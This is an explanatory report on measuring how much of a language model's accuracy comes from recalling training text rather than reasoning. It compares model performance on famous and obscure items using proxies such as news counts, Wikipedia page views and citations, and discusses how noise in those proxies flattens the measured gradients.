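# Using Variation in Media Salience to Separate Recall from Reasoning in Language Models

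## Recall, reasoning and the idea of comparing famous with obscure items

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it on a vast collection of writing, which contains the answers to many of the questions people later ask it. A correct answer may therefore come from reasoning or from recall of the training text. Measuring how well a model reasons requires separating the two, usually without access to that text. One approach is to compare the model's performance on famous items and equally hard obscure ones, because people write far more about some events, people, companies and problems than about others. If the model does much better on the famous items, the difference might show how much of its performance comes from recall.

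### Training text and the cutoff

Before training, software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model takes in a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the many millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts the actual next token better (Chang and Bergen, *Language Model Behavior*, 2023). When training ends, the text is gone and only the parameters remain. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens, from sources including web pages, reference works, source code and synthetic text written by earlier models.

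Collection has to stop at some point, which gives each model a knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training text contains little or nothing. The difference between little and nothing matters because collection can continue past the stated cutoff. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a cutoff of 30 April 2026, while the training summary gives 6 August as the latest collection date. In its *Models overview*, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, lists both a "training data cutoff" and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date through which the model's knowledge is most extensive. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the training data cutoff is July 2025 and the reliable knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Such a gap would be expected if people keep writing about an event for months after it happens, because the training text would then include less about the last months before the cutoff.

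Researchers can estimate a model's training cutoff by testing the model. *Dated Data* (2024) measured how well several older models predicted New York Times articles from successive months and found that prediction worsened in early 2020, just where the models' web text ended. In *TiEBe* (2025), a set of questions about notable world events, accuracy fell and refusals rose for events from 2023 to 2025, around the tested models' cutoffs. Neither method identifies a sharp cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), Paleka, Goel and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model's official cutoff was October 2023, and it did not identify a meeting. Once the prompt gave its cutoff as November, it correctly answered 15 November. The researchers concede that this could have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a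 visit in October.

### What a correct answer leaves open

A *closed-book* answer is one the model gives using only its parameters and the prompt, without search or other tools. Suppose someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the model replies "Austin". It may have learned that question and answer as a unit, or it may have combined two facts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku handled this question, an internal representation of Dallas being in Texas connected to one of Austin being the capital of Texas. When the researchers swapped the Texas concept for California, the output changed to Sacramento. The model had therefore combined facts in this case, which the answer "Austin" alone could not have shown.

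Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reliably show whether it used recall or reasoning. To add 36 and 59, Claude used one internal path to estimate the sum and another to determine the last digit, but when asked for its method, it described the standard one of carrying the one. Examining the internal computation directly is slow. Anthropic estimated that this took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of only tens of words, and its method still captured only a fraction of the computation.

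Test scores have the same ambiguity on a larger scale. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) notes that a model may do well on a qualification exam for humans because it has acquired expertise or because its training text included past exams. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) reports that models sometimes answered school mathematics problems correctly even when the experimenters removed every written reasoning step. The models may have worked out those answers internally or memorized them.

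Here, *recall* means producing an answer because the training text stated it. *Reasoning* means deriving an answer rather than retrieving it from training text, possibly with the help of remembered background facts. The Dallas answer therefore counts as reasoning, even though the model remembered both of the facts it combined.

Recall also covers more than copying. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) reserve "memorization" for near-exact reproduction of a token sequence, such as continuing an encyclopedia article on Mount Everest word for word. Memorization tends to fail once the wording changes much. They use "comprehension" for factual associations that survive a paraphrase, such as giving the mountain's height however the question is phrased, and "reasoning" for a search through intermediate steps whose number depends on the problem. This report counts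 both memorization and comprehension as recall, because in both cases somebody wrote the answer down and the model trained on it. Some questions can only be answered by recall. Nwadike and colleagues note, for example, that nobody can derive that treating a lack of evidence as proof is called "appeal to ignorance".

Many questions draw on both recall and reasoning. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) compared the internal states of small open models on reasoning-heavy and memory-heavy questions and took the average difference between them. Questions' positions along that difference rose steadily with a separate rating of how much reasoning each one needed (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.75 in two models), rather than forming two separate groups, and programming tasks fell near the middle. This is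 stronger evidence about which kinds of question engage which internal state than about how the model reached any single answer.

Comparing famous with obscure items is a plausible way to separate recall from reasoning because the two seem to draw on different training text. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly each of 5 million training documents had influenced two models' answers to 40 factual and 40 mathematical questions. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when it occurred elsewhere in the sample. Documents that demonstrated the method were influential instead. The mathematics was simple (two-step arithmetic, slopes, linear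 equations), so the result may not carry over to forecasts or legal cases. Still, it suggests that extra articles about an event should help recall of that event more directly than they help reasoning.

### Questions, answers and outcomes in the training text

*Contamination* is the presence in training text of test questions, their answers or the outcomes a model is meant to forecast. Training text can contain an outcome without containing the question about it. Suppose an examiner writes a question today about whether a government would survive a confidence vote in March 2024, and the model's training text runs through 2025. Because the question is new, a search of the training text would not find it, but the text may contain hundreds of reports of the result, which are enough for the model to recall the answer.

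The training text may also contain a question without its result, for example if the question was posted on a forecasting website before the vote. The model then cannot recall the outcome, but Paleka and colleagues point out that it can still copy the probabilities human forecasters posted. For a mathematics problem, the relevant item to recall is the answer or worked solution, which may circulate with the problem or separately.

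Contamination is hard to rule out by matching strings of words, because this misses paraphrases and translations. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites audits that put leakage at 1% to 45% across popular question-answering tests. In a milder form of contamination, the training text contains many similar problems but neither the test question nor its answer. Nwadike and colleagues imagine one model that has seen three school mathematics problems and must work out the fourth, and another that has seen ten thousand and completes the next by following a familiar pattern.

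### From an event to an answer

Several steps separate an event from a model's answer to a question about it, and each can weaken the link between the event's fame and the model's recall of it.

*Media salience* is how much public attention an item received, measured by, for example, news articles, page views or citations. *Exposure* is the amount of a model's training text that is about the item or states its answer. The two differ because much of what people write never reaches the model. OpenAI says that its crawler does not bypass paywalls or enter password-protected pages, that it respects publishers' opt-outs, and that developers filter public datasets for quality and remove duplicates. Anthropic's *model training notice* describes similar limits for its crawler. A wire story printed in four hundred newspapers could therefore be reduced to a handful of copies in the training data, while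 a long discussion on an open forum might be kept in full.

Outsiders can rarely count how often a model was exposed to an item in training. European Union rules now require developers to publish summaries of their training content, but the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these give sizes only within broad ranges and that their level of detail takes account of trade secrets. Researchers therefore use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for exposure, and they usually choose media salience.

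After training, a model can recover only some of this text. Chang and Bergen write that models are more likely to memorize passages that occur more often, and they cite work in which removing duplicates cut verbatim memorization by up to a factor of ten.

A model's answers may also not reflect what it has retained. *ViAdminShift* (2026) tested models on Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform. Many that knew of the change still gave the old map when asked a plain question, possibly because so much older text describes it. Fame also affects whether a model answers at all. Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declined to answer by default, including when given an invented name, but that recognising a well-known name such as Michael Jordan's suppressed this default. If a test counts refusals as errors, a model could score worse on obscure items simply because it declines more of them.

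### Two confidence votes

In an invented example, two parliaments each have 99 seats, of which the government holds 47, the opposition 45 and a small party 7. The small party's leader has complained about the budget, and the opposition calls a confidence vote. The government survives by 47 to 45 if the small party abstains, but falls by 52 to 47 if that party joins the opposition. One vote took place in a large country and led the news for weeks, while the other took place on a remote island, where a single local paper reported it. Both happened before the model's cutoff. Each prompt contains the place and date, the same facts, and the question of whether the government survived.

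One pair proves nothing, since a coin toss gets half of such questions right. But suppose a researcher collects several hundred pairs, and the model is right on 85% of the famous votes and 65% of the obscure ones. The change in accuracy as salience rises is the *salience gradient*, here 20 percentage points. Let *r* be the share of outcomes the model recalls correctly and *a* its accuracy on the rest, where it has to reason. Overall accuracy is then

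*r* + (1 − *r*) × *a*.

If the model recalls none of the obscure outcomes and reasons equally well about both kinds of vote, then *a* is 0.65 for both groups and *r* is about 0.57 for the famous votes. The model would then have remembered more than half of the famous results.

Fame may help reasoning as well as recall. Text about the large country may mention that its small party threatened two earlier governments and abstained both times. A model that remembers this can make a better forecast even if the result never appeared in its training text. If *r* is zero and *a* is 0.85 for the famous votes, the same 20 points appear with no recall of outcomes. *Procedural Knowledge at Scale Improves Reasoning* (2026) provides some experimental support for this concern. It describes a pilot study that gave models short passages of either relevant facts or problem-solving procedures before a question.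 Both kinds improved performance, but procedures usually helped more.

### Why call it a natural experiment

The direct way to tell recall from reasoning would be to train the same model twice, with and without the reports of an outcome, and compare the answers. Ruis and colleagues call such retraining intractable for any interesting number of documents. When investigators cannot assign a treatment themselves, they usually look for a *natural experiment*, in which circumstances outside their control determine who receives it in a way that resembles random assignment. The classic example is London's cholera epidemic of 1854. One water company drew from the Thames below the sewage outfalls and another from above them, and the areas they supplied were mixed almost haphazardly across the city. The physician John Snow compared the districts and found far more cholera where the water came from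 downstream.

In the comparison of famous and obscure items, exposure plays the role of the water supply. Editors and readers decided how much attention each event got without any thought of testing a language model, but their choices were not haphazard. Large countries get more coverage than small ones, and if their confidence votes are also easier to predict, that difference (a confounder) would produce a gradient by itself. The comparison therefore counts as a natural experiment only under further assumptions.

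It also holds only for closed-book answers, which a model gives without looking anything up. OpenAI offers web search as a tool for GPT-6 Astra, and a model that can search may find the island newspaper's report in seconds. The gradient would then measure what a search engine can find. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) distinguishes leakage through a model's parameters from leakage through information that reaches it at the time of the forecast. Restricting the search to old pages does not reliably prevent the second kind. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" with results limited to before 2020, they got pages about American politics, an association that dates from the Capitol riot of January 2021. Even without search, the prompt can contain recent news. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison pointed out a passage in the standing instructions for Claude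 Opus 5 that describes a dispute over export controls from after the model's training cutoff. A tester therefore has to check those instructions too before treating an answer as closed-book.

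## Measuring media attention as a stand-in for training text

The usual proxies for exposure are counts of news articles, Wikipedia page views, web searches and, for scientific papers, citations. Nobody designed these measures to predict what a language model trains on, and each leaves something out. A few developers publish their training text, which lets researchers count mentions directly and check how closely the other measures track those counts.

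### News articles

GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) is a free source of article counts. Its software monitors broadcast, print and web news in more than 100 languages and records who did what to whom and where, using standard event codes. GDELT publishes these records with the articles' web addresses but not their text. *Selection Bias in News Coverage* (2019) describes its two main tables, one of events and the other of each event's mentions by news sources.

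Each row in GDELT's events table records an event, and a single sentence in an article can produce several rows. *The Drivers of Global News Spreading Patterns* (2023) gives an example based on GDELT's documentation, a sentence in which the United States criticises Russia for deploying troops in Crimea, where a clash with the soldiers has injured ten civilians. The software records three events: the criticism, the deployment and the clash. Counting rows would therefore make a complicated war look more heavily covered than a simple one with the same number of articles. For this reason, Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, counted distinct web addresses when comparing articles per conflict event across 22 countries. The events table holds only one address per event, so later articles about the same event appear only in the mentions table.

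The number of distinct addresses still only approximates the number of distinct articles. Bhargava's *Tech Brief* lists a dozen addresses that all led to one Reuters story. The GDELT Project recrawled 88 million pages and reports in *Looking Back On Four Months Of The Global Difference Graph* that 2.59% of articles redirected to another address and that publishers had deleted 1.5% within a week.

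GDELT's data also has gaps. *ReGKG-2025* (2026) reconstructs part of GDELT's knowledge graph, a companion dataset, because the original lacks the period from 14 June to 2 July 2025. *Measuring Organizational Influence on Digital News* (2026) excludes months in which sites owned by news chains blocked GDELT's crawlers. An event during one of these gaps would look obscure however much people wrote about it. In a quality review written before 2020, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that US media were overrepresented in GDELT, and could not work out how the software combines individual articles into events.

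Media Cloud, a research archive, has collected articles from the feeds of 1.1 million outlets since 2008. Researchers search it by keyword and then have to decide which of the matching articles are about the event. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events*, measured the errors in this process. They searched 42 million articles from the first half of 2020 for coverage of 470 disasters and terrorist attacks, and had annotators label a sample of the matches. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of matches that are correct with the share of relevant articles found, up to a maximum of 100. Keyword matching on titles scored 57.6, and adding the first three sentences raised this to 79.3. Having GPT-3.5 check each candidate article raised it to 94.0. Accuracy varied widely between events, and for some only about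 a fifth of the keyword matches were correct. In a study that compares events, these differences would cause errors in measured salience.

Coverage was extremely uneven. The median event had 13 English-language articles, the most covered had 2,405, and some had none. Because of this spread, researchers usually use the logarithm of the count, so that going from 10 articles to 100 is the same step as going from 100 to 1,000.

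A count of these articles does not show whether a model trained on any of them. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, has supplied much of the text for language models, and it runs a separate crawl of news sites. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) compared that crawl with GDELT for January to June 2023. The two were similar in size, at 104 million and 96 million articles, but only 5.4% of web domains appeared in both. The news crawl also contained more than 92,000 pages from the shoe company Nike. A GDELT count can still track exposure if the same events attract attention everywhere, but most of the articles it counts are not in Common Crawl's news archive.

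### Page views, searches and citations

Wikipedia page views measure how much people read about an event, not how much they write about it. They are free, dated and tied to a specific article, so the count for a village excludes views of a celebrity with the same name. However, an event may share a page with a longer conflict or be spread over several pages. The counts also begin only in July 2015, so for older events they measure later curiosity rather than attention at the time. *Naming places makes AI models fabricate disaster damage* (2026) combines page views in the twelve months after a disaster with the article's length and its number of language editions. Adding up views over a period is a choice that may matter, because Li and Shi (2026) found in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* that models' recognition of 258 news events followed the peak of attention rather than its persistence.

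Google Trends reports the relative search volume for a term, scaled so that the highest volume in the requested period is 100 and calculated from a random sample of searches (*The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends*, 2020). The sample changes, so the same request can give different results on different days. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models* (2021) reports a correlation as low as 0.496 between two samples for the same topic and region. The noise is worst for rarely searched terms, which are the obscure items needed for a salience comparison. Averaging repeated downloads reduces this noise.

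Google Trends also makes it hard to compare many items. *Aggregating Google Trends* (2017) notes that the tool reports only whole numbers, so an item with a thousandth of the most popular item's searches rounds to zero. Chaining comparisons between items of similar search volume avoids this, but each link adds some error. Series that span January 2022 have another problem. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (2025) cites evidence that a change in Google's sampling that month raised the reported volumes.

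The number of results that a search engine returns can be a misleading measure of how much text exists, even though it looks like a more direct one. In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) counted the search results for scientific papers, using each paper's title and authors as the query. A paper called "Is this tragic or comic", which had no citations, returned 49.3 million results, presumably because the short phrase matched unrelated pages. Citation counts are far more stable, but they include only references by other scholars, and a paper with few citations can still be famous among bloggers or journalists.

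### Counting in open training text

When a developer publishes the training text, researchers can search it. Infini-gram, an index built for this purpose, counts how often a string of words occurs in trillions of tokens. It matches exact strings, so the count depends on how the string is written. Zhong and colleagues searched one such corpus for the titles of papers with more than 4,096 citations and found an average of 661 occurrences per title. When they capitalised every word of the titles, the average fell to 18. A title with a count of zero may therefore still appear in the corpus with different formatting.

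Direct counts also tend to count names rather than facts. A training corpus may mention a minister ten thousand times but report the result of one confidence vote only twice. For a question about that vote, the two reports matter for recall, while the ten thousand mentions are closer to background knowledge. Even an exact count of names is therefore an imperfect measure of whether the model saw the answer, and page views and article counts have the same weakness.

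### Three validation studies

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) counted how often entities are mentioned in the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train the OLMo 3 models, whose developers publish the full training text. They sampled 5,000 entities of each of five types (people, places, organisations, artworks and products) from Wikidata, a public database, and used GPT-4.1 to remove ambiguous aliases, such as "us" for the United States. They kept the 200 least mentioned and 200 most mentioned entities of each type, 2,000 in all, and compared their counts with page views up to the end of 2024. They also asked two OLMo models which of two entities was more popular, and used the answers to rank the entities.

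The table gives the average rank correlation with exposure across the five types, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Measure | All 2,000 entities | Rarest 1,000 | Most frequent 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Judgments of the 7-billion-parameter model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Judgments of the 32-billion-parameter model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

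The correlation of 0.755 is inflated because the sample contains only very frequent and very rare entities. A measure that ranked every frequent entity above every rare one, but ordered each group at random, would score 0.75. Page views are therefore good at separating the very famous from the very obscure, but much worse at ordering entities within either group. Among the rarest people, the correlation was 0.003, perhaps partly because their counts are so close together that chance determines their order. A study of moderately known events cannot rely on the 0.755 figure.

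The larger model's own judgments tracked exposure slightly better than page views did. When a model's training text is secret, its judgments could stand in for exposure, but using them to explain the model's accuracy would be somewhat circular because they partly reflect what it has retained.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, found much weaker agreement between measures. They had built a network of 432,562 facts to study how changing one fact in a model damages others, and they needed to know whether entities with many links were also popular. For each entity, they compared the number of facts pointing to it (links), its 2024 page views, and how often its name appeared in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles (text frequency). Across 35,868 entities, the Pearson correlations between the logarithms of these measures were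 0.413 for links and text frequency, 0.335 for page views and text frequency, and 0.260 for links and page views.

This sample includes the middle of the distribution, which probably explains much of the contrast with the OLMo study. The text was also a sample of about 100 million tokens rather than a training corpus. The sports broadcaster ESPN and the computer company Dell each had at least 15 links but appeared in the text only once. The researchers dropped entities that scored zero on any measure, so the comparison leaves out many of the most obscure ones. Agreement was best at the top, where eight of the ten most frequently named entities were also in the top tenth by links.

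Zhong and colleagues compared citation counts first with other measures and then with models' errors. They used 6,048 papers in 13 groups, from 0–2 citations to more than 4,096. At first, the average number of search results was highest for the least cited papers because of a few absurdly high values like the one above. After several trials, they removed the top 20% of values in each group. The average then stayed near 3 up to 128 citations and rose to 282 in the top group. The untrimmed medians also rose, from 2 to 182, so the trimming did not create the trend.

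Average occurrences in the training text also rose with citations, from 0.02 in the lowest group to 661 in the highest in OLMo 2's corpus, and from 0.02 to 85 in RedPajama, an open imitation of the text used to train Meta's first LLaMA model. But the median was zero in every group except the top one in OLMo 2's corpus, where it was 4.5, so a small number of frequently mentioned papers produced most of the rise. Citations therefore predict the average exposure of a large group better than the exposure of any one paper.

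The researchers asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 papers, given the title and year. They defined the error rate as the share of invented or missing names among all the names in the true and generated lists. The rate exceeded 98% for papers with 0–2 citations and fell to 36%, 36% and 17% respectively for the most cited. Each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by 34% to 36%, after adjustment for field, year, title length and number of authors. Nobody can work out a paper's authors from its title, so this gradient is good evidence that citations track the training exposure that recall depends on.

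The models may still have seen the obscure papers. When GPT-4o was instead asked to choose among four author lists, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, even on papers with 0–2 citations. It may have chosen some lists because the names suited the topic. Its accuracy fell but stayed well above chance when the wrong lists included a real collaborator of the first author. The steepness of a gradient therefore depends on both exposure and how the question is asked.

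### How a noisy proxy flattens the gradient

Suppose that *x* is the base-10 logarithm of an item's exposure, and that accuracy rises by β percentage points for every unit of *x*, which means for every tenfold increase in exposure. The researcher sees only a proxy, *w* = *x* + *u*, where *u* is random error that has nothing to do with the item's exposure or difficulty. A straight line fitted to accuracy against *w* will have an expected slope of

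β × λ, where λ = Var(*x*) / (Var(*x*) + Var(*u*)).

The factor λ is the proxy's *reliability*, the share of its variance that comes from real differences in exposure. It equals the square of the correlation between the proxy and exposure.

In a hypothetical example, accuracy rises by 8 points with each tenfold increase in exposure, and the variance is 1 for log exposure and 3 for the error in the proxy. The proxy's reliability is then 1/4, and its correlation with exposure is 0.5. Some items with 10,000 page views really have more exposure than items with 1,000, while others just happen to have a high count. On average, only a quarter of the logarithmic difference in page views is real, so the two groups' exposure differs by a factor of 10^0.25, or about 1.8, rather than 10. The accuracy gap between them is 8 × 0.25 = 2 points.

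Someone who took those 2 points at face value would conclude that recall hardly matters, when the true gradient is four times as steep. A flat gradient is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless the researcher also knows that the proxy is good. (The loss is smaller if the study reports the gradient per standard deviation of the proxy. The slope then shrinks by the correlation rather than its square, here from 8 points to 4.)

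The validation studies give some idea of realistic values. If the rank correlations from the OLMo study are treated as ordinary ones, page views have a reliability of about 0.57 across the whole sample, which would reduce 8 points to 4.6. Reliability is about 0.17 among the most frequent entities alone, leaving 1.3 points, and about 0.01 among the rarest, leaving almost nothing. A proxy's reliability depends on the sample, and choosing items from both extremes raises it by increasing the variance of exposure.

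Zhang and colleagues' correlations need different handling because all three of their measures are noisy. If the measures all reflect one underlying quantity and their errors are independent, the correlation between any two measures is the product of their correlations with that quantity. The reliability of page views is then 0.260 × 0.335 / 0.413, or about 0.21, which would reduce 8 points to 1.7. This reliability estimate may be too low, since links and text frequency both depend on what Wikipedia covers and could share errors.

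Dividing the observed slope by the reliability recovers the true slope, but it enlarges the uncertainty by the same factor. At a reliability of 0.25, an estimate of 2 ± 1.5 points becomes 8 ± 6. Averaging several proxies is often better. If three measures each had a reliability of 0.25 and their errors were independent, their average would have a reliability of 0.5 and the observed slope would be 4 points, which is a good reason to use composite indices like the one for disasters.

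### Language, timing and filtering

The formula assumes random error. Errors that follow a pattern can flatten a gradient further or make it too steep.

Nemkova describes GDELT as biased towards English but deliberately accepts this because models also train largely on English text. The argument is partly persuasive, but the two biases may not match. El Ouadi and Beskow found that most articles in both GDELT and Common Crawl's news archive were in other languages, with English making up 36% and 44% respectively. If a model has trained on Burmese reports that an English-language count misses, the count will understate how much of the model's training text covered events in Myanmar. If the model answers questions about those events well, the measured gradient of accuracy against media attention will be too flat. If the events are also harder to predict for unrelated reasons, the gradient will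 be too steep. Comparing events within one country or language avoids much of the problem.

Media attention after a model's training cutoff cannot have added to its training text. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting page views at the date when OLMo's training text ended, and they cite Greenland as a subject that became much more popular later. Zhong and colleagues used citation totals from September 2025, almost two years after GPT-4o's cutoff, and they acknowledge the mismatch. These totals would make a paper that gained most of its citations in between seem famous even though it was obscure in the training text. Even a twelve-month window after each event is too long for an event that took place three months before the cutoff, because the last nine months fall after the cutoff.

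Deduplication and filtering also change how article counts relate to exposure. Media Cloud's software merges copies of a story by comparing simplified web addresses and titles, and Bhargava estimates that this identifies about 25% of stories as duplicates. But it compares stories only within the same outlet, so it still counts every newspaper's copy of a wire report, while a developer may remove most of those copies from the training text. Suppose that, as a result, exposure rises only about threefold for each tenfold rise in articles. A true gradient of 8 points per tenfold rise in exposure would then appear as roughly 4 points per tenfold rise in articles, even if the proxy had no random error.

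The rate at which news articles become training text can also change over time. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) counts articles from state media in FineWeb, a filtered English training corpus made from Common Crawl. These articles made up 0.2% to 0.5% of pages in each crawl between 2013 and 2020. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of those pages in a 2013 crawl and 66% in one from early 2020. Two events covered by the same number of articles could therefore have different amounts of training text, depending on which outlets published the articles and when.

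## How recall of facts rises with exposure

Nobody can deduce the city where a poet was born, so a closed-book model that names it correctly has either recalled it or guessed. Such questions show what a salience gradient looks like when reasoning contributes almost nothing.

### Counting the documents that hold an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, matched thousands of trivia questions to the training documents that might answer them. Their software identified the main entity in each question and in its answer, then searched 2.1 terabytes of text and counted the documents that mention both. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it counted documents that mention Dante and Florence. It could recognise an entity under several names. The researchers then asked the questions of models whose developers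 had published the training text, mainly the BLOOM and GPT-Neo families.

Accuracy rose with the document count in every model. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about 10 documents mentioned both entities and more than 55% when about 10,000 did, an average gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents.

The counts are rough. When the researchers read one matching document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Counting documents that mention both entities still worked better than counting those that mention only the question's entity. The single-entity count also correlated with accuracy, but not among questions whose two entities appeared together in fewer than five documents. A famous name seems to help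 mainly because more of the facts about it appear in print.

To check whether rare questions are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered the same questions with the source text in front of them. People did best on the rarest questions, and models given the relevant paragraph showed the same pattern. Rare questions are therefore no harder to read, but their answers could still be harder to memorize, for instance because the names are unusual.

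To test causation, the researchers trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a filtered web corpus. They then sampled 100 questions from each band of document counts, deleted every document that matched those questions, and trained a second model from scratch on what was left. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many matching documents, while both models did badly on questions that had few.

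This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall, but the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, so the second model trained for 30% fewer steps and was slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues compared the two models only on the affected questions, which makes it impossible to separate the effect of losing the answers from the effect of losing everything else in those documents.

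### Page views and the PopQA questions

Counting entity pairs requires the training text and a lot of computing. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, used Wikipedia page views instead. Their test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions on 16 types of facts from the Wikidata database, such as who directed a film or which country a place is in. They measured each question's popularity by the monthly page views of its subject.

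The models were again more accurate on popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a GPT-Neo model with 20 billion parameters scored 16%, compared with 25% on the whole test, and GPT-3 scored 19%, compared with 35%.

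How much accuracy rose with popularity depended on the type of fact. It rose steeply for questions about film directors. For questions about countries, accuracy was high and showed no trend, because a model can often guess a country from the sound of a name. A researcher who tested only countries might have wrongly concluded that exposure does not affect recall.

The two groups disagreed about whether larger models would close the gap. Mallen and colleagues found that extra size helped mostly with popular subjects. Kandpal and colleagues found steady gains even on questions with fewer than 100 matching documents, but the gains were slow. They extrapolated that a BLOOM model would need more than 10^18 parameters to match people on one test, nearly six million times as many as the largest one had. Their introduction gives 10^15 as an example, a thousand times fewer, so the trend line is a poor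 guide to the actual number.

### Following recall through a training run

Fully open models later let researchers track recall during training. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested successive checkpoints (copies saved during training) of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated each fact's frequency by counting the training documents that contain both its subject and its object in the relevant language. The link between frequency and recall was weak after 41 billion tokens of training and strong after 125 billion. At the last checkpoint, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the logarithm of frequency correlated with the probability of recall at 0.93.

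Frequency is less informative about any single fact. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the frequency cutoff that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it did not. This rule was right for 82% of facts in English, 84% in Greek and only 60% in Spanish. The best cutoff was 108 documents in English, 352 in Japanese and 3,485 in Arabic. (Such a cutoff exists for any rising curve, so it doesn't show that learning switches on at that point.)

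The model recalled many facts below the cutoff, including 209 in Arabic and 330 in Russian. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these to transfer from English. The model's internal representations of these questions were closer to those of the English versions than they were for rare facts it got wrong. But many of the recalled facts concerned continents or religions, which have few possible answers, so the model may have guessed some of them. If transfer is the main explanation, a count of local-language reports will understate a model's exposure to an event that the English-language press also covered.

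In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) tested causation with less compute than training a model from scratch twice would take. They started from an early checkpoint of an OLMo 2 model, altered the next stretch of training text and repeated only that stretch. They chose facts, such as which country a town is in, that the original model had first answered correctly at the end of the stretch. They replaced the documents that mention both the town and the country with unrelated ones.

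Accuracy on those facts fell but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above the score from always giving the most common answer. Replacing every document that mentioned either entity, 17% to 44% of the documents, stopped the learning completely. Moving matching documents forward from a later stretch led the model to learn some facts sooner. Accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, which largely answers the objection to the earlier retraining experiment.

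Documents that mention both entities therefore explain only part of the learning. Some pairs may have appeared in earlier text, or the model may have connected two entities through a third. Mentions of a name alone may aid learning more than the trivia results suggested, which is mildly encouraging for salience measures based on names. However, the experiment covers only the early training of two fairly small models, so it provides little evidence about which facts models retain at the end of training.

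### The minimum frequency for learning a fact

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) asked how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. They created biographies of hundreds of thousands of fictional people, giving each person a random birth date, birthplace, university, subject and employer so that no model could infer one detail from another. They then mixed the biographies with ordinary web text in different proportions and trained models of various sizes.

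Recall rose abruptly as biographies took up more of the training text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text or less, but recalled about 80% of the details when they made up 40%. At 20%, accuracy stayed near zero even after the researchers extended training until this model had trained on each biography about 200 times and a smaller model had trained on each about 3,000 times. Recall therefore depends on a fact's share of the training text as well as the number of times it appears.

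Their explanation is that a model has limited capacity, and training allocates it wherever it most reduces prediction error. Suppose that the error on web text falls with model size *M* in proportion to *M*^(−α). One more unit of capacity then reduces that error by an amount proportional to *M*^(−α−1). The same unit spent on a fact reduces error in proportion to *f*, the fact's frequency in the training text. Storing the fact is worthwhile only if *f* exceeds a *threshold frequency*, which follows a power law:

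*f*(threshold) ∝ 1 / *M*^(α + 1).

Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283 from the error on web text, which predicts an exponent of about 1.28. They also measured the exponent directly by varying how often different biographies appeared and finding the frequency at which accuracy dropped below 80%. This gave an estimate of 1.15, which implies that a model ten times larger can learn facts about 14 times rarer.

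The theory also predicts that if a model is just below the threshold, discarding some biographies will increase what it learns, because each remaining one takes up a larger share of the text. This held up in one experiment, where keeping 56% of the biographies raised accuracy across the full set from near zero to 40%, while keeping 62.5% left it near zero.

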